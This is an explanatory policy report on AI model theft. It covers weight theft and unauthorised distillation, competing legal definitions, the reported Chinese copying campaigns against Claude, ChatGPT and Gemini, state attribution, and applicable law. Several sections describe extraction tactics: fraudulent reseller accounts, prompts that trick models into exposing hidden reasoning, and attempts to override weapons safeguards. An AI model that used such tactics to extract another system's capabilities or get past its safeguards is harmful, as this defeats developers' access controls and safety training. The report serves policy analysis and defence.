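# International Norms Against State-Backed AI Model Theft and the Limits of One-Country Sanctions on Online AI Services

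## What counts as stealing an AI model, and why do governments now argue about it?

"AI model theft" loosely covers two acts. Weight theft means taking the file that makes up a trained AI model, by hacking the developer or through an insider. Unauthorised distillation means sending a great many requests to a developer's online model and training a second model on the answers, although the developer forbids this. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of unauthorised distillation, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind and said, according to TechRadar, that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

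American officials tend to call both acts theft. Part of the dispute is whether distillation counts as theft, which depends a good deal on what the copier obtains.

### What a copier can take

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output is good enough. Once training ends, the weights are the model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Helen Toner (2026) estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out. Toner heads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

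Most of the leading American companies keep the weights on their own computers or with a contracted cloud company. They sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send a request and get an answer back. The customer never receives the weights, and the company can charge for use, monitor it and close the account. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Nobody needs to steal these weights, and the developer cannot take them back. Several Chinese companies release models this way, and American firms build on them. Anysphere, for example, made the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor from a Moonshot AI base model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

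A thief who gets the weights of a closed model gets all of its abilities. According to Toner, the thief does not need a world-class team, months of research or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief can also modify the model and build on it. Because the copy runs on the thief's machines, the developer cannot see how people use it or shut it off.

Toner distinguishes the model itself from what goes into making one, namely algorithms, training data and chips. In Toner's account, the thefts all involved these inputs and not a frontier model's weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Hackers also took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies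 training data to American AI companies.

### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015, for models that recognised images and speech, as a way to squeeze what a large "teacher" model had learned into a smaller "student". In that version the student learns from the teacher's full spread of probabilities. Given a photograph, a teacher might put 0.90 on dog, 0.09 on wolf and 0.01 on truck, and the wolf figure carries information that the bare label "dog" would lose. If the teacher gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training adjusts the student to make

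$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

as small as possible, which happens when the two spreads match.

A company that distils its own model can use the model's probabilities and internal states, but an outsider using an API often has only the teacher's outputs, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Outsiders therefore use a cruder method to copy today's chatbots. The copier picks a skill, such as repairing software, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it. A program sends them through the API and stores each answer with its prompt. The copier discards the bad pairs and trains the student on the rest. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's answer more probable. After enough pairs, the student begins to give answers like the teacher's,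 even to prompts that were never sent to the teacher.

Distillation requires a student model that is already capable enough to learn from a stronger one. A developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next piece of text, using enormous amounts of text, and then refines it in post-training. Post-training includes imitating good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and practicing hard problems with a reward for solving them (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a stronger model's output can help in this process.

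Synthetic data is the clearest example of how ordinary training can resemble copying. Good text on the internet is finite, so developers ask a model to invent scenarios and tasks, then train the next model on the results. Someone copying a model does the same with a better model that belongs to somebody else.

Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, and they show a student model how to reach it. Many American developers hide them for this reason, and copiers write prompts that trick the model into revealing them. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a variant in which the copier submits its own model's reasoning and asks the stronger model to criticise and improve it.

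A strong model can also filter duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors out of a training set that came from elsewhere.

The copier also uses the stronger model to grade the student model's work during reinforcement learning. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little intelligence, according to CNAS, but judging whether a program still works after someone translates all of it into another programming language takes a lot.

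When a company uses a stronger model only to clean or grade training data, its student model may never train on a sentence that the stronger model wrote. The word "copying" doesn't fit this well, because the company is using the stronger model's judgement rather than its text, but a developer that forbids rivals to train on its outputs will object just as much.

Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. The CNAS paper says the model being distilled runs on American computers, which saves Chinese developers' scarce chips for other work. Neither Toner nor CNAS can say how much distillation helps. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so closely, and the CNAS paper acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same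 large model twice, with and without the distilled data.

The Frontier Model Forum's chief worry is that a student model can acquire its teacher's advanced coding or scientific ability with little of its safety training. The US government also has military and commercial concerns. US authorities estimate that this copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in revenue a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

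Yet distillation is a common technique. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model and released the small versions openly. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. Academics distil commercial models for research, and companies mostly accept this as long as it doesn't produce a commercial rival. Even Anthropic, one of the accusers, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The prompts look much the same whether the distillation is legitimate or not, so a definition of the forbidden kind has to rest on something other than the technique.

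### Three definitions that do not match

Security engineers have an older term, "model extraction". *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists it among eleven types of attack on AI systems, sorted by technical method. Policy writers have adopted the term, and *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) uses it interchangeably with "distillation attack". Policy writers' definitions depend on whether the extraction was permitted and, often, on the nationality of those who did it.

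The CNAS paper defines adversarial distillation as extracting the capabilities of US systems at scale, through unauthorised access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for anyone under its jurisdiction or direction. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive open licence, from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and often breaks the developer's terms. A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction meets this definition if it involves getting round access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaching terms that specifically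 forbid training on the outputs.

| | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum | H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model | American | Any developer's | Closed model with a US owner |
| Who copies | Someone working for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction | "Malicious actors" of any country | Anyone, but penalties fall only on foreign persons |
| Must it be large-scale? | Yes | No | No; volume serves as evidence of purpose |
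| Must a government direct it? | No | No | No |

The definitions leave gaps. If a start-up in Paris opens an account under its own name and trains a rival product on an American model's answers, in breach of the terms of service, H.R. 8283 treats that as an attack. The start-up becomes an "entity of concern", a label the bill extends to any foreign person who attempts such an attack. The CNAS definition excludes the start-up because no foreign adversary benefits. If the start-up were in Texas, its conduct would still meet the bill's definition of an attack, but the bill's penalties would not apply. A hacker who copied the weights file would fall outside H.R. 8283 because its test concerns "querying", even though the bill's preamble lists model weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire. The CNAS definition might just cover the hacker, since it includes unauthorised access to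 "supporting infrastructure", although it is plainly aimed at API traffic.

None of the three definitions requires government involvement. Under the CNAS definition, a private Chinese company qualifies because China has jurisdiction over it. H.R. 8283 would have officials look for and report material help from foreign governments, but that help would have no bearing on whether an attack took place. A rule against *state-backed* copying would therefore need to add a requirement of government involvement.

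Under H.R. 8283, training that complies with the owner's terms is also not an attack, so a company can change what the federal government may punish by rewriting its terms. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that the bill relies too heavily on terms of service. Critics prefer a narrower test of deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, according to 何 (2026) in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. That test would spare the Paris start-up, but it would also miss the conduct described in the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), where, in TechInformed's summary, the copier uses *legitimate* access to probe a model at scale. The sponsor of H.R. 8283 offered it again in June with the same definition, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In October two other members of Congress proposed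 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work out a definition with industry, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reported.

### Norms, export controls and sanctions

A norm is a rule of conduct shared between states, usually without the force of law. A state that breaks one faces protest, a loss of reputation or retaliation in kind rather than a court case. The best-known example in this field is the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The critics of H.R. 8283 whom 何 cites want Washington to agree with Britain, Japan, Canada and France on common norms against state-backed model theft. China is not on that list, so this would be a norm among the likely victims. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word "norms" differently, to mean habits of responsible use among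 companies and researchers.

An export control is a rule that requires a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or sends them to certain parties. The US Commerce Department lists such parties on its Entity List, and a company on the list cannot receive controlled items, such as advanced chips, without a licence from the department. These controls apply to items that somebody ships or transfers, and according to CNAS, the department does not currently count answering requests through an API as supplying a controlled item.

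A sanction targets a person or company, whatever goods are involved. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the US president can declare an emergency and have the Treasury block a foreign party. Blocking freezes the party's property within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury's 50 percent rule extends the block to any company at least half owned by blocked parties. H.R. 8283 would allow such measures without requiring them, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that choice because being able to withhold sanctions gives Washington bargaining power. A CNAS paper proposes a lighter measure, an order that would bar American firms only from providing AI services to a named company.

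### From January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the White House adviser David Sacks, as Just Security recalls, spoke of "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.
- 12 February 2026: the Google Threat Intelligence Group published its account of extraction attempts.
- February 2026: OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).
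- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax by name.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share information on Chinese copying, as described in FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).
- 15 April 2026: Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283.
- 22 April 2026: the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously.
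- 23 April 2026: the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that blamed "industrial-scale" distillation on entities based mainly in China.
- 24 April 2026: the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, by Just Security's account of that week.
- July 2026: a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.
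- 8 September 2026: the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued their joint advisory, which Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* summarises.
- 22 October 2026: two House members introduced the bill that would have NIST help to define a distillation attack.
- November 2026: two House committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.
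- Early December 2026: congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

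## What do the known copying campaigns show, and is a state behind them?

Most of the public evidence about copying comes from the firms that complain of it, because only the company that runs a closed model sees the requests sent to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave accounts in February 2026, and US security agencies added theirs in September. In November, Reuters instead read what Chinese universities, companies and government bodies had written about distillation.

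### What the companies say they saw

Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the copiers got access through resellers, so the attribution depends heavily on how Anthropic identified them. It says it matched internet addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Accounts tied to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and the metadata led to particular researchers. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The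 timing of MiniMax's traffic coincided with its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

These would be good grounds for naming a company, but outsiders have to take them on trust because Anthropic described the records without publishing them. Anthropic also used the same post to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

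Knowing who sent a prompt doesn't show why they sent it. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any consultancy might do. Anthropic infers that the answers are used for training when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all on one narrow skill. Thirteen million exchanges about coding are hard to explain any other way, but 150,000 exchanges spread over several kinds of task would look much the same if they came from a small experiment.

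OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China in a memo that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News. In a passage quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said those employees had also written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Microsoft had made a similar accusation when DeepSeek released R1.

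The Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The copier instructed Gemini to write its hidden reasoning in the user's language, and Google concluded from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it caught the attempt in real time. It did not name the copier, and it attributed the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world. Google was the only large American developer to describe extraction attempts in general rather than selected cases, and it did not describe them as a Chinese practice.

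In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Its count for Alibaba had passed 151 million by 10 September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

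| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named again |

The Alibaba operators attached the same instruction to every request, which made Claude lay out its reasoning before it answered. More than 3,500 accounts shared that instruction, so Anthropic could treat them as one effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

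Moonshot passed some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from people who reached its models through certain outside coding tools. This is distillation only if the company also keeps the answers and trains on them. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering on its training systems. The September totals therefore measure unauthorised use of Claude, and only an unknown share of that use produced training data.

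### What would the answers cost?

Anthropic's February post gives the number of exchanges but not their length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, which puts the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns at a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens.

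Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, Anthropic's top model. At that rate, 150 billion tokens cost $7.5 million and 400 billion cost $20 million. These are upper limits, because Fable came out after the February campaigns and some of the tokens in an exchange belong to the prompt, which providers charge less for. Lambert's assumption about the length of each exchange affects the estimate even more than the price. The US agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which, taken literally, means roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, all the exchanges in the February campaigns would cost about $800,000.

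For the four companies with a September count, some 190 million exchanges at Lambert's lengths come to 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $95 million to $240 million at Fable's price. The copiers probably paid far less because, according to the US agencies, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

These sums weaken CNAS's argument that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" for well-funded firms in a cutthroat market if it did not benefit them. At February's prices, a company would try it for a modest gain, or just to find out whether it worked. The argument is much stronger for Alibaba, which at its peak was sending almost three million requests a day.

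### Kimi K3 and the September advisory

The US government's most specific claim is that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. A White House official made the claim that month. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated it in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their joint advisory, which says Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the wider claim that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

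The public evidence on K3 is circumstantial. The blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that the model identifies itself as Claude 15 percent of the time. Lambert explains how this happens in *How distillation is used today*. A model that learns by predicting the next token picks up groups of tokens that recur in its training text, and reasoning text taken from Claude contains such phrases. So K3 probably trained on some Claude text, but its self-identification doesn't show which Claude model produced the text or who collected it. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the author is also wary of tracing a model's ancestry from the words it uses often, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models trained on DeepSeek output.

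Lambert disagrees with the government about Fable. He thinks the timing was too tight for Fable 5 to have affected K3, though it could help later models. Anthropic's September report also gives the government's claim little support. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case in the report involved a Fable-class model. According to Infobae's summary, the company in that case was Z.AI, which found Fable's defences too hard to get past and turned to an older Claude. This doesn't clear Moonshot, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish. Lambert and the government could also both be right, if Moonshot gathered Fable answers too late for them to change K3 much.

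The dates in the advisory's section on DeepSeek are a bigger problem. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But the twelve include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025 according to Epoch AI, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed at the end of September. DeepSeek can't have used any of these four to train the R1 it released in January, and the last three had not been released by mid-2025.

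Loose drafting is the most likely explanation. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 through several updates. FDD recalls that when DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers suspected it of training on Gemini. It released versions of V3 until the end of the year. If the agencies meant whole families of models, most of the list is possible, although "mid-2025" would have to include the autumn. They may also have merged lists from two periods. Either way, readers can't tell from the list what went into the original R1.

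The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model with open weights in August 2025, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without evading any access control.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But buying that data would have added little to the figure. CNAS cites an estimate that R1's supervised fine-tuning examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens. Buying all of them at Fable's price would have cost $320,000. Any real saving came from research that DeepSeek didn't have to do, and nobody has estimated how large that saving was.

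DeepSeek may still have copied American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic accused it separately, on the basis of different records. But the agencies' entry on DeepSeek lists only model names and skills, and it cites only DeepSeek's own technical report. The entry adds official support to the companies' disclosures but little that a reader can check.

### What Chinese documents show

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It is the only one of these sources that doesn't depend on an accuser's private records.

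Much of what Reuters found was public. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan published a method for training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents. The researchers probably did not think they were stealing, since they published their methods.

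The quantities are far smaller than Anthropic's, and American academics do the same thing. The papers show that training on answers from American models was a normal, citable method in Chinese research before the accusations began, and that at least one of the accused companies used it under its own name. The papers provide no evidence about fraudulent accounts. Reuters also found that Chinese companies had since developed software to automate the process, and that specialist workers now prepare the material.

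Chinese government documents promote distillation as a technique. In January 2026 eight national agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial use, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged methods that need less computing power. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers had been asking the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

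### How much does copying help?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI used published results to estimate the gain from distillation. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up a tenfold gap. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 into smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a hard mathematics contest. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5 and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distillation saved the students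 several orders of magnitude of pre-training computation on an easier mathematics test, and several-fold on graduate-level science questions.

Because of that difference between subjects, Epoch AI distrusted any single benchmark and looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Olmo 3 also differed in other ways, so Epoch treats six-fold as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation in that case. Its overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation cuts the computing a company needs several-fold, but not ten-fold.

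These developers all distilled models whose full reasoning they could see, so an outsider who sees only Claude's final answers should gain less.

Lambert is more sceptical. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and probably the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. He thought the exchanges MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set was only 20 billion tokens. But adding a stronger model's answers to a training set sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and the best teacher is often not the strongest model. By the summer of 2026 Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important, because a growing share of training is reinforcement learning, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another company's model can supply the examples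 that start this process and can grade the attempts, but it can't make them.

Part of Lambert's argument is now out of date, because the September figures put DeepSeek at 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about eighty times the number he dismissed in February. His point about reinforcement learning still stands, since it doesn't depend on volume. The counterargument is that a copier who trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit of reinforcement learning without doing the search itself. American companies now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that China's lag of about three to six months could almost double without distillation.

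A sudden stop to distillation might show how much it matters, and one has nearly happened. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close off an exploit, found in August, that had exposed their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation mattered as much as Washington thinks, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might widen to nine months. But the US Commerce Department had also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Nobody can say whether any widening is due to the loss of data or the shortage of chips. One of the main rankings also changed its method during the same weeks, which makes the gap harder to track.

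Benchmark results don't distinguish between the possible causes either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, since technical skill is probably easier to extract, but the same pattern would appear if a company with few chips used them on the skills customers pay for.

Some of the better testimony comes from inside China. In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff not to distil other companies' models. One Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead. He accepted that stopping was already causing the company to fall behind. Zhang had no obvious reason to support the American position, although AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes reports from the time that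 he may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

### How close is the state?

Under international law, a state's responsibility for private conduct depends on its connection to that conduct. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, and for private conduct mainly in three situations. Article 5 covers a person or company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, but only while it acts in that capacity. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

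| What the government does | Is the conduct then the state's own? | Evidence on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Directs it | Yes (article 8) | No order has come to light; CNAS suspects coordination |
| Funds it | Not by funding alone | Small, openly published work at a public university |
| Encourages it | No, unless it later adopts the conduct (article 11) | Policy promotes the technique, not the copying of US models |
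| Tolerates it | No, though it may breach a duty of its own | US officials complained in July 2026; no commitment followed |
| Is aware of it | No | "Likely", according to the US agencies |

Article 5 is the easiest to rule out, because training a commercial chatbot isn't a governmental function, even if a state owns the company.

The case for state direction rests on similarities between the campaigns. CNAS observes that three companies seeking to copy different skills followed a similar playbook, and calls their efforts "possibly coordinated". But the companies bought access from the same kind of reseller, and according to Anthropic, the resellers ran the large networks of accounts. Customers of the same grey market would look alike even if nobody coordinated them. Companies also asked a ministry where the limits are, and ByteDance opted out. If they had been acting on orders, the companies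 would not have needed to ask, and ByteDance could hardly have refused.

Moonshot and DeepSeek's habit of forwarding customers' requests to Anthropic also suggests that no government was directing the operation. According to Exame, the forwarded material included sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state-linked actors. A government in charge would probably not have let its companies send that to a firm in San Francisco.

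One detail in Anthropic's February post does involve the Chinese state. DeepSeek asked Claude for safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. The company's need to comply with Chinese censorship rules is enough to explain this, since a chatbot that ignored them could not stay on the market.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University is public, so the state in some sense paid for the work on o1's answers, but the leading case weighs against attributing the work to the state on that basis. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan contras, but was not responsible for their particular abuses unless it had effective control of the operations concerned. Paying university salaries is much less involvement than that.

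The January 2026 policy package offers only general encouragement. For article 11 to apply, Beijing would have to adopt the copying campaigns themselves as its own. Chinese officials have defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the Commerce Department, but the embassy in Washington has denied the accusations, which is close to the opposite of adopting the campaigns.

This leaves awareness and toleration. The agencies say that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't claim any greater state involvement. American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for odds of roughly 55 to 80 percent. The word is too weak for the period since July 2026, when US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. The agencies also apply it to the earlier period, going back to late 2024, for which the claim is more informative, but they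 don't explain how they know.

A state tolerates copying when it knows about it, could act against it, and does not. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this rule binds them in cyberspace. The rule also requires an act that violates another state's rights, whereas a distiller breaks a company's terms of service. So even good proof that Beijing knew about the copying and let it continue would not, on current law, make China responsible for it. Such proof would also not make the campaigns state-backed as this report uses the term, so American officials who want a rule that covers them will have to ask for one about toleration.

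### State-backed theft of weights

Even less is publicly known about weight theft. The Google Threat Intelligence Group says that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks, although groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia all used Gemini for other work, such as researching targets. Google can only report what it detected, and a victim might not notice or announce a theft of weights.

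The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, comes closer to showing state involvement. A jury found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The files he stole concerned chips and the systems around them.

The clearest state-linked theft of AI technology in these sources is Russian. Anthropic's September report describes a hacking group that used Claude to automate much of its work and whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, targeted a maker of military drones, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered its architecture,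 hardware parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. The report does not mention theft of model weights.

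## Does any law already forbid copying a model through its answers?

No court is known to have decided whether a company may train a model on a rival's answers against the rival's wishes, but existing laws cover much of the conduct around the training, especially the use of false accounts. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026), by a law professor in Hong Kong, argues that the legal stakes depend on how the copier got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

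### Stolen weights are the easier case

A hacker who copies a weights file from a developer's servers breaks the law almost everywhere. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Trade-secret law also applies, both to hackers and to employees who take the file. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit that definition well. The owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, as they did against Linwei Ding.

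The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets nearly the same test and lists unauthorised copying of electronic files among the unlawful ways to get a secret. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids taking trade secrets by theft, fraud or electronic intrusion. These laws look alike partly because of article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. It obliges members to let owners of secret, commercially valuable information stop others from acquiring it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".

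A Chinese court has already protected a model's parameters. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model that turns users' faces into cartoon characters, and a company called Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its own app. The judges found the two models' architecture and layer data nearly identical and ruled on 31 March 2025 that Yiruike had competed unfairly, though they refused to protect the model under copyright law, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. Douyin won because the parameters matched, but a model distilled from another model's answers has its own parameters, so the same comparison would find no match.

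Even in a theft case, the victim has to show that the rival was involved in the theft. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to bring source code with them. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time because asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

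### Contract

A distiller who breaks a developer's terms of service breaks a contract, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract "the real battleground". The developer would have to show that the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

A developer's terms of service are harder to enforce when a laboratory buys the model's answers through a reseller, because the reseller accepted the terms and the laboratory may never have done so. The developer could still accuse the laboratory of inducing the reseller to break its contract, but would need evidence that the laboratory knew the terms. The terms also don't bind companies that find the answers elsewhere and never accepted them. If someone posts a million of Claude's answers online, such a company can train on them without breaching a contract with Anthropic.

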